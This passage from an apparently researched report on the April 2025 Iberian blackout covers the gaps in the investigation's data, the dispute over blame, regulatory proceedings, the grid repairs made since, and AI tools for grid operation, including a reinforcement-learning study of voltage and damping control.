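The European panel established the order of the main events but could not determine why many plants disconnected. This matters for blame because whether a plant broke the rules often depends on a voltage that nobody recorded.

### Missing recordings and reluctant companies

For many of the early trips, the panel never received a fault recording, which stores the voltage and current around a trip in fine detail. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the owners concerned all cited a lack of fault data. Without these recordings, investigators have to rely on control-room readings, which typically arrive every few seconds, while the whole third group of trips lasted 650 milliseconds. EPRI adds that some of the information about the first trips is contradictory.

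The panel warned that its list of events may also be missing some trips, because Red Eléctrica cannot observe every part of the grid. The panel had to estimate the size of some losses. The 208 MW that smaller wind and solar plants lost before the Granada trip combines output cuts and disconnections. It therefore does not separate plants that reduced output because the price had fallen from plants that disconnected on overvoltage and were already part of the cascade.

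The panel also could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because Spain had too few phasor measurement units, according to Digital Substation. These devices record voltage and its angle many times a second, using satellite time.

Some data existed but arrived late. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E's leaders wrote to Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, asking for help with data collection. Their letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), relays Red Eléctrica's complaint that distributors and generators were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. Modern Power Systems reported that the investigating panel was still missing some of the Spanish data in October 2025. Portugal and France had delivered theirs on time, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

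The Spanish government's committee had similar trouble. Its report, published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, describes a request to 67 companies and other organisations for permission to disclose their data. One agreed, three wanted to approve the text first, six refused and 57 gave no express permission. Delays were common at shared substations, where several owners had to agree whether to cooperate. In some cases the owners' joint company had the information soon after the request but took much longer to hand it over. Granada and Seville were both shared connections.

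Companies had a reason to be careful about what they gave the committee because, according to its report, it could pass evidence of possible infringements to authorities with the power to punish them, though it had no such power itself. This doesn't show that anyone hid data, but an investigation is likely to have gaps when it depends on voluntary evidence from companies that might be punished.

EPRI points out that the public reports also do not document which decision-support software Red Eléctrica's control room had, or how it performed that day. This matters for any proposal to add AI, because without that information nobody outside the company can tell whether the operators lacked a useful warning or received one and could not act on it.

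### How a clock error can reverse cause and effect

The panel also found that not all recordings carried sufficiently accurate times. Suppose plant A trips, and this makes plant B trip 30 milliseconds later. If A's clock is 40 milliseconds fast and B's is exact, the records show B tripping 10 milliseconds before A, so B looks like the cause. In general,

recorded gap = true gap + (error of B's clock − error of A's clock)

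where a positive error means that the clock is fast. If each clock can be wrong by up to e in either direction, the recorded order is certain only when the recorded gap is longer than 2e.

If each recorded time could be off by up to 50 milliseconds (an assumed figure), three pairs of consecutive trips in Red Eléctrica's list could have happened in the opposite order. The recorded gaps are 80, 27 and 40 milliseconds. The plants in each pair are in different provinces, so they are unlikely to share a clock.

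Even smaller timing errors can change an explanation. At Badajoz, 118 MW disconnected 0.988 seconds after the first trip there. If a relay with a one-second delay caused this, its timer must have started 12 milliseconds before the first trip, so if the recorded times are exact, something earlier must have raised the voltage. But if a clock or the relay's timer was off by 12 milliseconds, the first trip could have been the cause.

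Clock errors can also affect who is found at fault. One instrument showed 435.4 kV at the moment of the first Badajoz trip, just above the 435 kV up to which older plants had to stay connected. If that instrument's clock was slow compared with the relay's, it took the reading after the trip, and the high voltage may have been a result of the disconnection. If its clock was fast, the voltage had passed 435 kV before the plants disconnected, and an older plant was entitled to trip. Software trained on such records would have the same ambiguity in its training data.

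### The finding on a cyberattack

The government's cybersecurity group found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout. According to La Moncloa, it collected about 133 gigabytes of data and checked more than 1,000 public internet addresses. The group concentrated on the 15 minutes before the collapse and looked back no more than seven days. It found no malicious code, no unauthorised access and no sign of an intruder moving between office networks and the networks that control equipment.

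The group limited this conclusion to the organisations it had analysed. Some of them did not collect their activity logs centrally or did not keep all the useful ones, so finding no traces there is weaker evidence for the conclusion. The group planned on-site checks at Red Eléctrica and at other companies' control centres, but planned to collect only documents and data from the power stations. It therefore examined the stations least closely, although the unexplained fault behind the 0.63 Hz oscillation was probably inside one of them.

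This gap in coverage is not a sign of an attack, since a badly tuned controller can produce the same kind of oscillation. High voltage, fixed power factor and relay settings also explain the cascade without an attacker. According to The Sun (Malaysia), ENTSO-E board chair Damián Cortinas told Reuters that nothing in the panel's findings indicated a cyberattack. The government's group found security weaknesses, including poor separation between office and control networks, but no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

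### Too few plants, or plants that did too little

The main dispute is between Red Eléctrica and the large power companies. In June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that one group of plants had tripped incorrectly and another had failed to control voltage as procedure P.O. 7.4 required. A year after the blackout, the company went further in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), stating that the official reports showed it "did not fail" and that no breach of its own had led to the collapse.

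The companies' association, Aelec, blames the schedule. Its president, Marina Serrano, appeared before an inquiry in the lower house of parliament on 23 June 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). She argued that Red Eléctrica had run the grid with the least synchronous generation of the year and had left a structural weakness in voltage control uncorrected despite repeated alerts (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

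The government's committee found fault with both Red Eléctrica and the power plants. It noted that fewer plants with voltage control were running than in previous weeks and months. There were also fewer than Red Eléctrica had scheduled, because the company had not replaced a unit that broke down the evening before. The committee also found that the plants that were running absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected. One unit in the south behaved visibly differently from the others, although it had reacted as expected during an earlier overvoltage.

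Red Eléctrica claimed more in its anniversary statement than the reports support. The committee listed the unreplaced unit among the contributing factors. ENTSO-E's panel assigned no liability to anyone, but that does not clear the operator.

La Moncloa gives Spain's gas capacity as 24,562 MW, of which owners had declared 7,426 MW unavailable for 28 April. That left about 17,100 MW, so Red Eléctrica had other plants to choose from, but the national figure does not show how much of this capacity was in the south.

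It is harder to say how much one more plant would have helped. EPRI notes that Spain required large synchronous plants to offer a reactive range of only 15% of rated active power, while most grids require them to be able to absorb at least 33%. At the Spanish minimum, a 400 MW gas unit absorbs 60 MVAr. That would have nearly doubled the 74 MVAr that southern conventional plants were absorbing before the final rise, but it is only slightly more than a third of the absorption lost in the Granada trip. Many units can absorb more than the minimum if their controls use the capacity.

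The two accusations are therefore connected. Running more plants would have made the weak responses matter less, but each extra plant would have helped less if it had responded as weakly as the others. The records show that both the number of plants and their response were low, but not which shortfall was decisive.

The records also don't settle whether the generators' weak response was illegal, since some of them may have had exemptions. EPRI writes that Red Eléctrica could order a plant in real time to change its voltage target or reactive power, which conflicts with Albustami and Taha's description of the procedure. If Red Eléctrica could have ordered plants to absorb more reactive power and did not, it shares responsibility for the shortfall.

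### Early trips and the N-1 criterion

Red Eléctrica has a strong case that the disconnections at Granada and Cáceres were too early, since the reported voltages there were within the required range. Its case is weaker at Badajoz. Without a fault recording, neither the owner nor Red Eléctrica can prove whether the voltage was too high.

Red Eléctrica also argues that no operator has to prepare for so many failures. Red Eléctrica (2025) described the blackout as an accumulation of circumstances that went far beyond the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single element. The number of failures did exceed that criterion, but if the consequences of losing one element caused the collapse, the grid did not meet it.

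So the argument depends on whether losing the Granada transformer set off the later trips. If it did, the grid failed after a single loss, which the morning's security calculations had not foreseen. If the Badajoz trip had a separate cause, Red Eléctrica's description is fair. The 19-second interval and the missing recordings leave both explanations open.

### Earlier warnings

Aelec's claim that there had been warnings has good support. Companies told the government's committee that voltage had been unstable on 31 January, 19 March, 22 April and 24 April 2025. According to Strategic Energy, the committee's report traces the crisis to the April episodes, and Red Eléctrica's report differs on the starting point. EPRI adds that voltages had exceeded their limits in several previous years, sometimes disconnecting generation or consumers. On the morning of the blackout, operators made more than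 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage.

The earlier episodes show that Spain had a recurring voltage problem before 28 April, but because they ended without a national collapse, they don't show that anyone could have predicted one. The disconnections on 22 April were also a warning to plant owners, who could have checked their relay settings.

### The rules for renewable plants

Renewable energy associations reply that the law did not allow their plants to control voltage, and the 2014 decree supports this. EPRI notes that nearly all other grids with a large share of renewables had abandoned fixed power factor 10 to 20 years earlier. It considers the practice workable if other equipment controls voltage quickly, but Spain had little such equipment. Its grid had one STATCOM and no synchronous condensers, which are rotating machines that supply or absorb reactive power without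 generating electricity.

Cortinas has likewise said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The decree is a good answer to the charge that solar and wind plants did not respond to the voltage, but it does not excuse relays that tripped too early. Plants are partly excused for sudden output changes, because Spain set no general limit on how fast a plant could change its output.

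If the rules were inadequate, some of the responsibility belongs to those who wrote and approved them. One speaker at the Congreso de los Diputados inquiry said the energy regulator, CNMC (the National Commission on Markets and Competition), was mainly responsible for the slow adaptation to solar power, but that Red Eléctrica also has influence because it can ask for changes. CNMC had accepted occasional voltages up to 435 kV, and ENTSO-E lists three CNMC employees among the panel's members. CNMC now decides whether companies broke the rules, and it may be partly responsible for the weaknesses in those rules.

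### Sanctions, inquiries and courts

CNMC opened its first cases on 17 April 2026, one against Red Eléctrica and 19 concerning plants of Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola, Repsol and the Basque Energy Agency, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). It announced a second group on 24 April, again for possible infringements (CNMC, 2026). Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* explains that most of these involved similar breaches that CNMC did not link as directly to the blackout. CNMC stressed that opening a case does not mean that a company caused the blackout.

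Three days later it opened a "very serious" case against Iberdrola over how the company managed nuclear production on the day of the blackout, according to Ara's *New disciplinary file for "very serious" offense against Iberdrola* (2026). Only two other cases are in that category, one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and one against a company called ANAT, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

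None of the cases had led to a final fine by 3 December 2026. CNMC had calculated its first proposed penalties, for minor infringements with a maximum of €600,000, and was preparing to send them to the companies, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). In June, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible total at €558 million, which the outgoing president of CNMC left for her successor to decide. El Español reports that the regulator could reduce some cases from serious to minor, which may lower that total.

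The CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Proceedings can take up to 18 months, depending on how serious the infringement is. If the 18-month limit applies to Red Eléctrica, its case could last until October 2027.

The regulator has also criticised Red Eléctrica outside these proceedings. In October 2026 it called on the company to supervise more closely the power stations that restart the grid, and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026). In November it cut the company's incentive payment for operating the grid in 2025 by 84%, partly because the use of gas plants to stabilise the grid had increased sharply (Economía Digital, *La CNMC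 castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas*, 2026). Aelec, by contrast, accuses Red Eléctrica of running too few such plants on 28 April.

Consumers are already paying part of the blackout's cost. The regulator, CNMC, set the cost of restoring the grid at €38.7 million and added it to electricity bills, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). Consumer associations objected, but CNMC said it had no power to charge the state budget instead.

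The parliamentary inquiry has mostly given the parties a place to argue their cases in public. The heads of Iberdrola España, Endesa and Naturgy testified on 20 April (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), before Serrano appeared in June. Under Spain's constitution, the inquiry's conclusions do not bind the courts. Companies can appeal in court against fines once CNMC imposes them, so a ruling in most of the cases is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

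## The repairs made and recommended since the blackout

Spain began changing its grid rules within seven weeks of the blackout, long before any ruling on who was at fault. The European panel added its recommendations in March 2026, but published counts of them differ. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, gives 17, and Digital Substation gives 21. Power Magazine lists 23, of which 21 are new and 2 amend recommendations from an earlier blackout, so the count of 21 probably leaves out the amended ones. All the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

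When the recommendations came out, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that Spain had already carried out or begun many of them, and promised to study whether the rest were practical. Two days earlier, the regulator, CNMC, had published a more detailed account, *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026). The table follows that account, with later figures for renewable plants.

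| Weakness | Repair | Status in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants at fixed power factor | Voltage control under the revised P.O. 7.4 | In service at some plants, voluntary |
| Sudden changes in plant output | Limits on the rate of change | Ordered and in service, but not for all plants |
| Weak response from conventional plants | Stricter and more frequent checks | Proposed, under study |
| Shunt reactors switched by hand | Automatic switching | Recommended; more reactors planned |
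| Operating limit of 435 kV | European range of 380 to 420 kV | Recommended |
| Unsuitable relay settings | Checks by grid operators | Recommended |
| Small solar inverters that trip early | Better tolerance of high voltage | Recommended |
| Poorly damped oscillations | More monitoring, better-tuned stabilisers | Recommended; upgrade plan proposed |
| Defence plans based on frequency | Plans that also react to voltage | Recommended, under study |

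### Renewable plants in voltage control mode

Under the revised P.O. 7.4, renewable plants can volunteer to adjust their reactive power to follow setpoints, or target values, that Red Eléctrica sends in real time. Plants that don't volunteer must still hold a set power factor.

The first plants began following setpoints on 17 March 2026. By 30 October, Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 GW of the 32.5 GW that could take part (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). Enabled plants have passed the technical tests, but they do not all provide the service continuously. Enabled capacity grew by 5 GW in the latest three months the regulator analysed. At that pace, the remaining 17.5 GW would take until about September 2027.

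The CNMC counts 28 GW of plants on the transmission grid, 23 GW of them solar, that are new enough to follow setpoints without further investment, so equipment is not the main obstacle. It has suggested studying whether to make the service compulsory for these plants, and perhaps for older ones too.

Red Eléctrica has also changed what it asks of conventional plants. In June 2025 it set a narrow voltage band of 400 to 405 kV for the basic service, and it later widened the band to 390 to 410 kV so that generators could respond in proportion to the voltage. Suppose a unit can inject or absorb 60 MVAr and moves from full injection at the bottom of the band to full absorption at the top. It has to change by 120 / 5 = 24 MVAr per kilovolt in the narrow band, but only 120 / 20 = 6 in the wide one. The gentler response avoids abrupt changes that would age the machine, but at 406 kV the unit absorbs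 only 36 MVAr instead of 60. Above 410 kV, where much of the Spanish grid was before the collapse, the unit absorbs the full 60 MVAr with either band.

Checks on conventional plants have changed less. Red Eléctrica proposed stricter checks in September 2025, but companies objected that they would be costly and technically difficult, and the regulator, the CNMC, decided to study them further. It accepts that sampling every five minutes is suitable only when the voltage is fairly stable.

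### Limits on fast output changes

At the end of September 2025, Red Eléctrica told the CNMC that fast voltage changes were occurring again. The voltage had stayed within its limits, but the company warned that such changes could disconnect several plants or consumers at once. It again blamed abrupt output changes at solar and wind plants, and said that trading in quarter-hour blocks had made them more frequent.

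The CNMC approved emergency measures on 20 October and renewed them every two weeks until 19 January 2026, when it adopted them for up to a year before a review. Plants that take part in automatic frequency balancing must now change output along a preset ramp, even when they are not providing that service. Red Eléctrica had already imposed ramps on large plants covered by the 2020 order. Other changes settle more of the schedule the day before, which leaves fewer corrections for the last minutes.

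A plant at fixed power factor still absorbs less reactive power as its output falls, but a ramp makes the loss gradual. The 500 MW cut on 28 April removed about 100 MVAr of absorption in less than a minute. Spread over 15 minutes, the same cut would have removed about 7 MVAr per minute, slow enough for operators to connect a reactor. Many older plants and most plants on the distribution grids are still outside the rule.

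### Reactors, voltage limits and relay settings

Sources differ on how strongly the panel recommended automatic reactor switching. According to Power Magazine, the panel said grid companies should introduce it. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) paraphrases the advice as a call for detailed analysis and, where appropriate, a common European approach. In July 2025 the Spanish cabinet added reactors and synchronous condensers to the national grid plan. The CNMC wants them to be operated in a way that suits a more variable voltage, subject to a cost-benefit analysis.

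An automatic reactor can use very simple logic, connecting when the voltage stays above one level for a set time and disconnecting when it stays below a lower level. At Olmedilla, the voltage passed 420 kV about 27 seconds into the final rise, so a reactor there with a 420 kV threshold and a five-second delay would have connected about 25 seconds before the Granada trip. The 0.2 Hz oscillation would not have triggered it if the average voltage was below 420 kV, because each swing would have stayed above the threshold for less than 2.5 seconds.

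The voltages at which a reactor connects and disconnects must be far enough apart. At the sensitivity measured near Granada, about 0.009 per unit per 100 MVAr, a 150 MVAr reactor lowers the voltage by roughly 5 kV. If it connected at 420 kV and disconnected at 417 kV, it would disconnect again and repeat the cycle. Reactors at neighbouring substations also need different delays, or they could all connect at once and pull the voltage too low.

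The voltage limit is harder to change because several rules conflict. Two European regulations contain an exception that lets Spain require plants to stay connected indefinitely at up to 435 kV. Industrial safety standards treat anything above 420 kV on a 400 kV grid as an overvoltage, which standard equipment is not built to withstand permanently. Spanish procedure allows 435 kV on certain occasions, but nobody has defined them. The CNMC wants a single rule with enough margin between normal operating voltages and the voltage that plants must withstand.

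The panel wants grid operators to check relay thresholds and minimum delays, including those on transformers that serve several plants, such as the one at Granada. It also recommends a routine check after any unexpected trip. Spain lacks some of the information needed to choose new thresholds safely for older plants. A European regulation gave these plants three months to tell Red Eléctrica what voltages they could withstand, but the CNMC has found no record that they did.

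Shared connections also pose a legal problem, because the CNMC had difficulty identifying who owned some of them. A decree-law of June 2025 would have made the owners jointly liable for incidents, but parliament did not ratify it. The CNMC now suggests creating a public register or handing these lines and substations over to the local grid company.

### Small solar plants, oscillations and defence plans

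New requirements for small solar inverters will not automatically apply to those already on roofs, since European connection rules cover existing plants only if national authorities extend the rules to them. Better data would help in the meantime. An order specifying which plants must send live measurements was still pending in March 2026, more than six years after the CNMC gave its opinion on a draft. The government has separately proposed collecting aggregate data from installers and inverter manufacturers. The CNMC agrees that grid companies need more data, but has reservations about imposing duties on firms outside the electricity sector.

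The panel recommends more phasor measurement units, to detect and locate oscillations in real time, and better tuning of power system stabilisers, which vary a generator's magnetising current to damp swings. According to Red Eléctrica, stabilisers in Spain were tuned to 0.15 and 0.2 Hz on the day of the blackout, well below the 0.63 Hz of the first oscillation. The company proposes a compulsory programme to install or update stabilisers, and to add similar functions to renewable plants where they would help. The CNMC supports this if the benefits justify the cost, and calls for regular tests because the frequencies to be damped can shift over the years. It also wants the protocol for damping oscillations to take account of voltage, because the damping measures used on 28 April raised it.

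Defence plans have changed least. The panel recommends that these plans detect rapid voltage changes, and that load shedding avoid disconnecting districts whose solar panels are supplying the grid. Spain's plan still has eight steps, all triggered by frequency, from 49.5 down to 48 Hz. The CNMC has asked for an assessment of how each step affects voltage.

### More gas plants in the meantime

While these repairs proceed, Red Eléctrica runs more gas plants than before to help control voltage, a practice known in Spain as "reinforced operation". El Español's *Las eléctricas rechazan el tope al gas* (2026) put the extra cost above €1,000 million in September 2026, and the newspaper's later *Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (2026) cites €3,570 million, though the two figures may cover different periods or use different baselines. Power companies and large industrial consumers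 estimate that all system services cost €4,750 million in 2026 up to mid-November, a rise of 38%, according to El Periódico de la Energía's *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste* (2026). That implies an increase of about €1,300 million, but gas prices also affect it, and reinforced operation was already under way for much of 2025. Red Eléctrica (2026) rejects the charge that it creates extra costs and says it keeps the grid secure at the lowest cost.

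The practice also depends on gas plants being ready to run. Vélez (2026), in *Las centrales de gas baten récords de “indisponibilidad” y añaden más tensión*, reports that their availability fell to a record low of 60.2% in October 2026. On the day of the blackout it was about 70%.

Evidence that the voltage has become steadier is mixed. Rouco found no unstable episodes after the blackout, but Red Eléctrica issued its warning in September 2025, after months of reinforced operation. Rouco may have examined a shorter period or used a stricter definition of instability. The company said then that some of the conventional plants meant to control voltage responded too slowly, so running more of them had not solved the problem. The CNMC believes that ramps have since made sudden changes less likely, but in March 2026 it was still asking for systematic, public monitoring of their results.

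Gas plants may gradually become less necessary for controlling voltage. Acosta reports that the CNMC found in its October monitoring that Red Eléctrica was scheduling fewer of them for voltage problems as more renewable plants joined the new service. This shows that the operator is relying on the new service, but not yet how the service would perform if voltage rose rapidly.

### Restoration plans that nobody had fully tested

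The CNMC examined the recovery in a separate report dated 30 September 2026, after inspecting nine hydropower stations and one distribution company. González reports that it called the recovery "swift and effective" even though no full test had been done beforehand. Some power stations in the recovery plans were unavailable when operators needed them, and others had to replace them. Qué!'s *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (2026) adds that some plans were out of date. The regulator wants Red Eléctrica to prevent overlapping maintenance at the stations in the plans and to make sure it learns of faults well in advance.

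The panel recommends realistic tests every three years to check whether stations can start without outside power and run a small isolated grid. It also wants joint exercises, rules for reconnecting solar plants, and communications that work for at least 24 hours without relying on public networks. During the blackout, voice systems failed at some distribution companies and generators, and solar output that nobody could control made some of the isolated grids unstable.

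### How quickly lessons reach the grid

The panel found the root causes very similar to those of a blackout in southeast Europe in June 2024. Investigators of that event had already recommended indicators of a weakened grid and national plans to ensure enough voltage support. The panel amended both recommendations to cover fast overvoltage.

The history of P.O. 7.4 is better evidence of slow adaptation than the ten months between the two blackouts. The first investigation took up part of those months, and Spain could hardly have built new equipment in the rest. Red Eléctrica proposed revising P.O. 7.4 in July 2021, and the CNMC ran pilot projects and worked out how to fit the service into European market rules. Approval took almost four years, and the first setpoints followed nine months later. By then, as Bialek points out, Portugal and many other countries already required inverter-based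 plants to help control voltage automatically. The output ramps, by contrast, took about a month from warning to approval, because they changed how existing plants operated and the regulator treated them as urgent.

### Simple automation with fixed rules

Most of the technical repairs automate a human action or add an automatic response where there was none, without needing machine learning. Voltage control mode, automatic reactors and reverse-power blocking all apply fixed rules to local measurements. ENTSO-E says the solutions can already be deployed, and its board chair, Damián Cortinas, said that voltage control "isn't about high technology", according to Science Media Centre España.

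Engineers can test such devices in advance against a known range of voltages, and the devices keep working if the link to the control room fails. They can still respond wrongly when conditions differ from what their designers expected, as happened with the stabilisers tuned to 0.2 Hz. People also have to coordinate the devices' settings across the grid and revise them as the grid changes.

The real-time setpoints under P.O. 7.4, by contrast, come from a control centre and can change the behaviour of many plants at once. The CNMC is considering a gradual ramp for setpoint changes too, since a sudden jump in the target could itself change the voltage suddenly.

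## What AI tools for grid operation have been shown to do

Red Eléctrica's control centre can now send voltage-control setpoints to many plants at once, and software could in principle choose those setpoints. There is little published evidence that AI has done this on a transmission grid. Grid operators use AI and related software mainly to balance active power and relieve overloaded lines, while researchers have studied voltage control based on machine learning mostly in simulation.

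The harm an error can do depends on the tool's authority. A forecasting tool predicts conditions such as tomorrow's power flows and leaves the response to people. An advisory tool proposes an action that an operator can reject. A tool with authority to act changes the grid without approval. An AI decision layer is a learned model whose output changes grid settings, either directly or through an operator who follows its advice.

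### Tools in control rooms in 2025 and 2026

| Tool and operator | Authority | Reads | Outputs | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer Autopilot, Swissgrid | Forecasts and acts | The balance of generation and consumption, and balancing offers | Orders for balancing energy | Continuously |
| GridOptions, TenneT (Netherlands) | Advises | Generation and consumption over a day | Proposals for reconnecting lines at substations | For the day ahead |
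| ToOp, on trial in Germany and Belgium | Advises | A grid model and forecasts | A choice of switching plans | Once per planning run, in under 15 minutes |

The Swiss tool has been used with all three kinds of authority. It began as an advisory tool that forecast the need for balancing energy, Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* (Swissgrid, February 2026). Operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much of their time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise its usage. Between January and May 2025 the company turned it into an autopilot that orders balancing energy by itself. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

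The autopilot's task is narrow. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the autopilot uses the slower, manually activated reserves first and keeps the automatic reserves for critical situations. If it orders too little, the automatic reserves can still cover the shortfall, so a moderate mistake probably raises costs rather than interrupting supply. Spain had no comparable backup against high voltage in April 2025. Swissgrid reports lower costs but gives no error rate.

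GridOptions and ToOp address congestion, which occurs when lines carry, or would carry, too much power. Both look for a better topology, the pattern in which switches connect the lines. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at TenneT, describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based advisory tools in a control room. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions covered only eight substations and was too slow for use within the day. It also attributes a 10 to 20% reduction in congestion to simple topology changes. Koster found that forecasts and proposals at TenneT still came from separate modules, and that operators had to search several systems when a forecast was wrong.

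*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes ToOp, which uses a genetic algorithm rather than a trained model. It makes random changes to candidate topologies and keeps the better ones. It tests tens of thousands per second with "DC power flow", a simplified calculation for AC grids that treats every voltage as nominal and leaves out reactive power, then checks the most promising with a full AC calculation. Planners have about 45 minutes for this work in Germany and less than 30 in Belgium, so ToOp has to finish within 15 minutes to leave them time for review. It leaves planners to check dynamic stability and short-circuit currents where necessary.

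*Network Topology Optimisation* (2025), by Britain's grid operator NESO, reports on partly developed topology tools at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. None of the tools handled line overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale, and only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning. One American tool for overloads had saved $100 million, and savings like this help explain why developers began with congestion. The first version of NESO's own tool, planned for March 2028, will also use the DC calculation and cover only overloads.

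Grid operators have begun using language models as control-room assistants. Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* reports that California's grid operator is piloting one for outage management. EPRI (2026) offers a test version of aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms. According to VDE (2026), the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has presented GridCompanion, which runs on the operator's own computers and supports analysis without intervening in the grid. A vendor's case study, Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), describes an agent that runs control-room studies and briefs operators on the results. These sources describe what the assistants are meant to do but do not measure how often the assistants are right.

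### Reinforcement learning on a nine-bus grid

Most research on AI that chooses grid actions uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives the state of a simulated grid, chooses an action and gets a score called a reward. Training adjusts the policy, the neural network that chooses the actions, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

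*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) cites the Iberian blackout as a motivation. It argues that operators responded to oscillations with an established protocol that was poorly suited to the grid's condition, and that people struggle to weigh overloads and stability at the same time. The paper presents an agent meant to weigh both.

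The test grid has nine buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet, with three generators and three loads. The agent sees which lines are connected, how heavily each line and transformer is loaded, how much power each load draws, and the output and voltage settings of the generators. It may take one action per step:

- connect or disconnect a line
- shift the output of one of two generators by up to 50 MW, in steps of 5 MW
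- change the voltage target of one of those generators by up to 0.05 per unit, in steps of 0.01
- do nothing

The third generator makes up any difference between generation and consumption. The software blocks impossible actions, such as disconnecting a line that is already open. The reward for a step is the sum of these terms:

| Result of the step | Points |
|---|---|
| The grid calculation has a solution | +1 |
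| Damping ratio of the least damped oscillation | +20 × the ratio, so +2 at 10% |
| Each overloaded line or transformer | −25 |
| Each overload that the loss of one line would cause | −0.5 |
| Shift in generation | −0.02 per MW |
| Change in a voltage target | −0.2 per 0.01 per unit |
| Third generator outside its limits | −0.5 per MW |
| The grid calculation has no solution | −10,000, and the episode ends |

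The researchers set these weights by hand, and the weights determine how much of one goal the agent will give up for another. Raising the damping ratio by 2.5 percentage points earns 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 points, which equals the penalty for one potential overload. The agent therefore scores higher if it accepts one potential overload in exchange for a larger increase in damping.

An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent learns to maximise the discounted sum

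G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ¹⁹r₁₉

where r is the reward at each step and γ is 0.99. The last reward still counts for 83% of its face value, so the agent has reason to accept a small cost now to avoid a large penalty later. A second neural network estimates the sum to expect from each state. If an action turns out better than that estimate, training makes it more likely in similar states. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far one update can change the policy.

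Papadopoulos and colleagues generated 60,000 episodes of randomly changing consumption and reserved 500 of them for testing. Each load drifts slightly and may jump once, typically by about half its nominal value. The jump has a 20% chance at each of eight steps, so about 83% of load histories contain one. The researchers chose these numbers themselves because they had no representative real data. Training each agent for 500,000 steps, the equivalent of 25,000 full episodes, took about 15 hours.

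Across five training runs with different random starting points, the full agents averaged 56.6 to 58.9 points per episode on the 500 test episodes, and agents trained without the damping term averaged 51.2 to 53.0. A "business as usual" policy, which acts only when there is an actual or potential overload, averaged −7.2. That policy is a weak baseline because it lost most of its points by letting the third generator exceed its limits, whereas real operators would have adjusted the other generators.

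In 50,000 simulated test steps, the agents had no failed calculations or growing oscillations. The worst average penalty for actual overloads was 0.05 points per episode. Each overload carried a 25-point penalty, so this is equivalent to one overload in 500 episodes. In the episode where an agent achieved its highest damping, the damping ratio was 15.4%, compared with 7.8% under business as usual. Each swing would then be about 38% as large as the one before it, instead of 61%.

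Better damping also made the simulated grid more resistant to short circuits. In all 20 episodes the researchers examined, the agent's final state tolerated a longer short circuit before the generators lost synchronism than the business-as-usual state did.

The experiment does not address the conflict that the paper identifies in the blackout, where Spain's operators improved damping with measures that raised the voltage. The agents also used voltage targets to improve damping, but their reward has no penalty for high voltage at the loads or for a small overvoltage margin. The only safeguard is a cap of 1.05 per unit on the generators' voltage targets. An agent for the Spanish grid would need such a penalty, and someone would have to decide how much damping a kilovolt of margin is worth.

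### An AlphaZero-style agent and the competitions behind it

Much of the other work on learned grid control grew out of *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE and its partners held from 2019 to 2023. Competitors submitted agents that had to keep a simulated grid running by relieving overloads. The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, a program known for learning chess and Go by playing against itself. The grid in that contest had 118 substations, and *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives an upper bound of 2⁵³² on the number of possible topologies. The accompanying demonstration left the final decision to a human operator.

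Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested which parts of the approach matter, on a smaller grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Their agent intervenes only when a line's load passes a threshold, 98% of its limit in the standard version. It then simulates sequences of switching actions, building a tree of possible futures. At each branch it tries the action with the highest value of

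Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of that action so far, P is how promising the neural network considers it, N is the number of trials at that branch, n is the number of trials of that action, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried and shrinks as their trials add up. The search therefore spends most of its effort on promising sequences without ignoring the rest.

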